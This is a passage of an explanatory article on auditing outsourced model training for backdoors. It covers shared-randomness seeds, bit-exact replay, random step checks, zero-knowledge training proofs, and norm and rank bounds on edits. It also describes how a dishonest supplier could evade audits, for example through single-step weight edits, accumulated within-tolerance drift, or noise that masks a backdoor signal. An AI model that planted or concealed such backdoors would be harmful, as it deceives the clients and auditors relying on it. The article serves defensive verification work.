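Coin-flipping protocols, which Blum introduced in 1981, solve this problem. Snoogle picks a random number, mixes it with random padding, and publishes a hash of the result, which fixes the number without revealing it. The bank then announces its own random number. Snoogle reveals its number, and the bank checks it against the hash. The seed is the sum of the two numbers, wrapped around at a fixed maximum. With single digits, 7 and 8 would give 5. The seed is random as long as one of the two parties chose at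 random. Snoogle can still walk away if it dislikes the result, so the bank should not simply let it start again.

Honestly generated random numbers rule out only backdoors planted through those numbers. Snoogle could use the bank's seed for the first layer and then edit the later layers or add a signature verifier, so the bank also has to check the rest of the training.

### Repeating the training bit for bit

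Running the same training program twice can produce different networks, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order of operations. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in training, add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that differs between types of chip. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that an auditor's results may therefore not match the supplier's, even if the supplier did everything correctly.

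Proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, deals with this by accepting results within a tolerance. The supplier saves intermediate versions of the network, and the auditor repeats selected stretches of the training, giving priority to those in which the weights changed most. Xia, Xu and Wang warn in *ReplayAudit* (2026) that a cheating supplier can stay within the tolerance at every step while the deviations add up. Suppose the auditor lets each step be off by 0.001. Honest rounding errors point in random directions, so after 10,000 steps they typically add up to about 0.1. A supplier who used the whole tolerance in the same direction at every step could move the weights by 10, if training did not push them back.

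If the training can be repeated exactly, the auditor needs no tolerance. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the company Gensyn trained to be exactly repeatable. The training software adds numbers in the same order on every chip and computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. The order of the training examples also depends only on the seed and the data, not on the number of GPUs. Open-1B has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, or word fragments. Anyone can repeat any of its 80,957 training steps on a different kind of processor and get exactly the same bits.

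On a cluster of 48 GPUs, this training ran about five times slower than it would have with optimised standard software. Partly for that reason, Gensyn used only a tenth as many tokens as were used to train OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B averages 31.9.

Repeating the whole run on one machine with eight GPUs would take about 116 days at the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, so they want many independent auditors to check a few steps each. Gensyn has published the network's state at every 100th step, which divides the run into about 810 stretches, each taking three to four hours to repeat on such a machine. If repeating each stretch from its starting state exactly reproduces the next published state, the whole run is correct.

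### Checking only some of the steps

Spot checks cost much less than repeating everything. In the system of Xia and colleagues, the supplier records every training step and seals the records with hashes. Only then does the auditor draw random steps to repeat, so the supplier cannot know in advance which ones to do honestly. If k of N steps are wrong and the auditor draws s of them, the chance of drawing at least one wrong step is

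1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps out of N. With N = 200 and s = 10, this is 41% for ten wrong steps, 23% for five and 5% for one.

Repeating randomly chosen training steps works best against a supplier who wants to save money, because skipping one step saves almost nothing and the supplier would have to skip many. But a supplier can plant a backdoor by editing the weights at a single step and training honestly afterwards. The auditor would have to draw 180 of the 200 steps to have a 90% chance of including that one. The odds are somewhat better in practice because the auditor also repeats the steps between the last saved state and each chosen step.

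Xia and colleagues try to choose better by focusing on steps where the supplier's records show unusual changes in the loss or the weights. In tests on a model with seven billion parameters, the most suspicious 15% of steps included 9 of 15 steps with the wrong learning rate, but only 1 of 15 where the supplier had skipped the update. When they used the method on a smaller model, the time needed to reach a fixed chance of drawing a wrong step fell by 49% and 67% in two cases with a wrong learning rate, but rose by 38% for skipped updates. A large edit to the weights should stand out if the supplier reports its size honestly. If the supplier reports an ordinary size instead, the auditor can detect this only by repeating that step.

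The exact repetition worked for all 2,100 steps that Xia and colleagues tested, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned them with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Their approach slowed training of the seven-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, much less than Gensyn's did, but the auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the supplier.

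The bank could also hire two suppliers for the same job and accept their results if they match. If the results differ, a referee uses a protocol described in *Verde* (2025) to find the first training step on which they disagree, and then the single operation within it. By repeatedly halving the range, the referee could find the step in a run as long as Open-1B's with 17 comparisons. The referee then repeats only that one operation to see which supplier is wrong. The bank pays for two training runs, and the method fails if both suppliers return the same dishonestly trained network.

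### Proofs that keep the data secret

A supplier unwilling to show an auditor its data or the intermediate weights can instead give a zero-knowledge proof of the training. It first publishes commitments, which fix the data and weights without disclosing them. For each training step, it then proves that the new weights follow from the old ones and the committed examples. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the supplier can fold these proofs into a single certificate for the whole run.

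Such proofs take far more computation than the training itself. Early work covered only simple models such as logistic regression. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that a later system, zkDL, can prove the training calculations for a network with ten million parameters in tens of seconds. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues report that Kaizen, which combines the proofs of many steps, takes about 15 minutes per step on the image classifier VGG-11. They consider proving the full training of a large language model impractical with current techniques.

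Fine-tuning is easier to prove because most of the weights stay fixed. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved LoRA training steps for models of up to 13 billion parameters. A step with a single training example took between 122 and 249 seconds to prove, plus 156 to 554 seconds to prepare the commitments. The bank could check each proof in less than four seconds. For the slowest model, a run of 1,000 steps with 32 examples each would take about 300 days if the time grew in proportion. The proof's security also assumes that discrete logarithms on an elliptic curve are hard to compute. A supplier with a large quantum computer could compute them and forge proofs.

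The table shows the sizes these methods had reached by late 2026.

| Method | Model | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition of full training (Donaghy and colleagues) | Language model, 1.61 billion parameters | Training about five times slower |
| Exact repetition of LoRA fine-tuning (Xia and colleagues) | Language model, 14 billion parameters | Same GPU type and software needed |
| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA fine-tuning (Liao and colleagues) | Language model, 13 billion parameters | Up to 13 minutes per training example |
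| Zero-knowledge proof of full training (Kaizen) | Image classifier VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |

Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by having the supplier prove only a finished model's score on test texts. The supplier commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds, however long the training took. But the proof does not show how the supplier trained the model. It amounts to running the bank's original accuracy test on hidden weights, and a backdoored model passes that test as easily as before.

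### What verified training takes on trust

A perfect training record shows only that the supplier followed the declared procedure. If the data contain poisoned examples, the model will learn from them even when the supplier trains it honestly, and Xia and colleagues exclude this case from what their audit can detect. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. The dataset they assembled for Open-1B contains 332 million documents, which would take a person more than ten years to read at one per second.

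Verified training still limits what the attacker can do. Kaneko showed that an attacker who can only poison the data can plant only rules that a defender could also learn from enough examples. This excludes cryptographic rules such as a signature check, as long as nobody has tampered with the starting weights or the training program. Verified training can also let an auditor query the data later. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the supplier commits to the data and the model and proves that the model was trained on that data. An auditor can then request calculations on them. For example, an auditor who suspects a certain phrase could ask how many training documents contain it, without seeing the documents.

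The supplier may have designed the training recipe itself dishonestly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verified training works for a client who knows what to run and lacks only the computing power. A client who also relies on the supplier's expertise has to judge whether the architecture, the starting weights and the training program are reasonable. If a shared software library contains a hidden flaw, an auditor who runs the same library will reproduce the flaw exactly. Donaghy and colleagues call their library proprietary, so anyone who cannot read its source code has to trust Gensyn.

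### Comparing a model with a trusted base

Many suppliers start from a published model instead of random weights. If the bank trusts that model and Snoogle claims to have delivered an exact copy, the bank can check the claim by computing the hash of each file. If the hashes match, the files are the same for all practical purposes, since nobody knows how to find two different files with the same modern hash. The check takes seconds or minutes and requires no knowledge of machine learning. The bank still has to trust that the base model is clean and that the hash it compares against is the right one.

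If Snoogle claims to have fine-tuned the base model, its weights will differ from the base weights. The bank can subtract one set from the other, but must then decide whether the difference came from honest training. If Snoogle hands over the data, the settings and the seed, the bank can repeat the fine-tuning exactly. If the bank has only the data, it can fine-tune the base many times itself to see what honest differences look like. The 100-step run that Xia and colleagues audited took about six minutes on one GPU, so a hundred such runs would take about ten hours. These runs would give the bank evidence but not proof, because it would still have to guess which feature of the difference to examine.

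Having the base model does not help the bank detect the noise-based backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues if the signal is weak enough for the corrected theorem to apply. The proof builds the auditor's test networks by adding the numbers from a sparse PCA problem to the original weights, and this still works if the auditor has those weights.

The theorem assumes, however, that the auditor has to accept the noise without an explanation. The bank could ask Snoogle for the seed that produced the noise, regenerate the noise, and subtract it and the base weights from the network's weights. An honest network would leave zero, while a backdoored one would leave multiples of the secret direction. Snoogle could not find a seed that produced the noise and the backdoor signal together, for the same reason that it cannot find one for a planted first layer. This protocol is an inference from the proof,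 and nobody has published it.

Some honest suppliers have a good reason to keep the noise secret. Differentially private training adds noise so that the model reveals little about any one person's record, and an auditor who could subtract the noise would undo that protection. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that a supplier can prove it added the declared noise at each step without disclosing it. For detection to be provable, the proof would also have to show that the noise came from a seed the supplier did not choose.

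Unexplained noise is therefore a reasonable reason to reject a model. Noise did not make Choudhary and colleagues' classifiers more accurate, so a customer loses little by insisting on a version without it.

### Bounding what an edit can do

With a trusted base, the bank can also limit the effect of an edit without knowing its purpose. The algebra below is elementary, but using it as a certificate against backdoors is an inference, not a published result.

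Suppose the last step of a loan classifier computes a score ⟨w, x⟩ from a list of features x and approves the loan if the score is positive. The margin is the distance of the base model's score from zero. If Snoogle changes the weights from w to w + e, the score changes by ⟨e, x⟩, and

|⟨e, x⟩| ≤ ‖e‖ × ‖x‖.

The decision therefore cannot change if the edit's length ‖e‖ is less than the margin divided by the length of x. If x has length 10 and the margin is 0.5, no edit shorter than 0.05 can change the decision. If Snoogle's edit has length 0.03, it can change the score by at most 0.3. The bound covers every direction and holds however much computing power Snoogle has, so the bank does not have to find a secret direction.

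The bound also covers triggered inputs. Suppose the base model gives an application a score of −0.5. Snoogle's edit adds at most 0.3, so the applicant still needs a trigger that raises the base model's score to at least −0.3. If the base model is not sensitive to tiny changes, a tiny trigger will fail. The bank also has to limit the length of x, because the edit has more effect on longer inputs.

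But the certificate covers only decisions that the edit leaves unchanged, and a bank usually pays for fine-tuning to change some decisions. The certificate is most useful for edits that are supposed to preserve behaviour, such as rounding the weights to save memory. If the supplier rounds 512 weights to the nearest 0.001, the edit has length at most 0.0113, and for features of length 10 it changes the score by at most 0.113. After fine-tuning, the bank could use the certificate to identify applications where the margin is large enough that the base and new models must agree, then look more closely at the rest.

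The bound is also pessimistic. A random edit to 512 weights typically changes the score by only about 1/23 of the maximum, because it is very unlikely to point in nearly the same direction as x. The bank cannot count on a change this small, because Snoogle may have chosen the edit to affect certain inputs.

Choudhary and colleagues' attack on ResNets changes only the final layer, so the bank could use a hash to confirm that the encoder is unchanged and then apply the bound to each picture's features. With several categories, one category's lead over another changes by at most the length of the difference between their edits, multiplied by the length of the features. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the backdoored edit was long enough to change a score by at least roughly 100 times as much as the noise typically does. The bank could therefore certify only pictures with a very large lead. It would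 be right not to certify the others, but it would also be unable to certify many pictures in the noisy clean network, where the bound is about 23 times the edits' typical effect.

### How depth weakens the bound

An edit to an early layer passes through all the later ones, and each can amplify it. Choudhary and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for random noise. It adds up the noise in every layer, multiplied by the greatest amount that each of the other layers can stretch a vector. The same reasoning gives a bound for an arbitrary edit E to one layer of a ReLU network without constant offsets:

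change in score ≤ ‖x‖ × ‖E‖ × (the maximum stretch of every other layer, multiplied together).

Here ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which the edit alone can stretch a vector. Suppose the network has ten layers and each can at most double a vector's length. The other nine layers contribute a factor of 2⁹ = 512, so the largest safe edit in the earlier example falls from 0.05 to about 0.0001. If Snoogle edits all ten layers, each edit must be about ten times smaller still. Ordinary fine-tuning is likely to exceed this limit, so the certificate will rarely cover a useful edit to a deep network.

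The bank can improve the bound by running the base model and measuring the vector that reaches the edited layer. The length of that vector replaces ‖x‖, and the product only has to include the layers after the edited one. If Snoogle edits only the eighth of the ten layers, the factor is 4 instead of 512. A supplier who wants a strong certificate should therefore change only the last few layers.

### Edits of low rank and edits to few weights

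A customer can also restrict the form of the edit. LoRA does this by writing the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 edit has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Its effect can depend on only eight independent directions in the layer's input, and an auditor can calculate which ones.

A rank limit of 8 would rule out most of the noise that hides Choudhary and colleagues' signal, because independent noise in a thousand units can span up to a thousand directions. Without the noise, the secret direction is easy to read from the edit. But the limit would hardly matter in their ResNet experiments, because the final layer has only ten units for CIFAR-10, so no edit to it can have a rank above 10.

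Limiting the number of changed weights would have a similar effect. The sparse PCA backdoor relies on noise in every coordinate to hide the few that matter. If Snoogle may change only 50 weights, the bank can list them and see which inputs they affect. The bank also has to limit the size of each change, because one very large weight can determine the output. If 50 weights change by at most 0.002 each and every input to the layer lies between −1 and 1, the score changes by at most 0.1.

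Neither limit rules out all backdoors. The signal that Choudhary and colleagues add to each layer has rank 1, so it would satisfy any rank limit. The limits remove the noise that makes their backdoor hard to find, but the auditor still has to decide whether a visible edit is harmful. LoRA starts from random numbers, which gives the supplier some freedom unless someone else chooses the seed. No one has published a proof of which backdoors remain undetectable under these limits.

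The table sets out what each assumption gives the bank. The last two rows rest on the inferences above.

| What the auditor can rely on | What becomes provable | Cost | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seed that the supplier did not choose, for a first layer that never changes | The first layer contains no planted key | Less than a second of computation | Edits to later layers; added components |
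| Public data, code and seed, with every step repeated exactly | The network is the one that the recipe produces | Slower training, and as much computation again for auditors | Poisoned data; a harmful recipe; flaws in shared software |
| Two suppliers, at least one of them honest | Which supplier is wrong, if they disagree | Two training runs | Poisoned data; a harmful recipe |
| A sound zero-knowledge proof of every step, including the seed | The same as exact repetition, without seeing the data | Up to 13 minutes per example for fine-tuning at 13 billion parameters | The same as exact repetition |
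| Random checks of sealed training records | A known chance of catching wrong steps | A fraction of the training cost | A single edited step that the auditor does not check |
| A trusted base model and its hash | The delivered file is an exact copy | Seconds or minutes | Backdoors already in the base |
| An edit smaller than the margin divided by the input's length | The edit does not change that decision | Little, but the bound is very weak for deep networks | Decisions with small margins; backdoors already in the base |
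| A limit on the edit's rank or on the number of changed weights | Which directions or inputs the edit responds to | Less freedom to adapt the model | Small backdoors that the auditor can see but not recognise |
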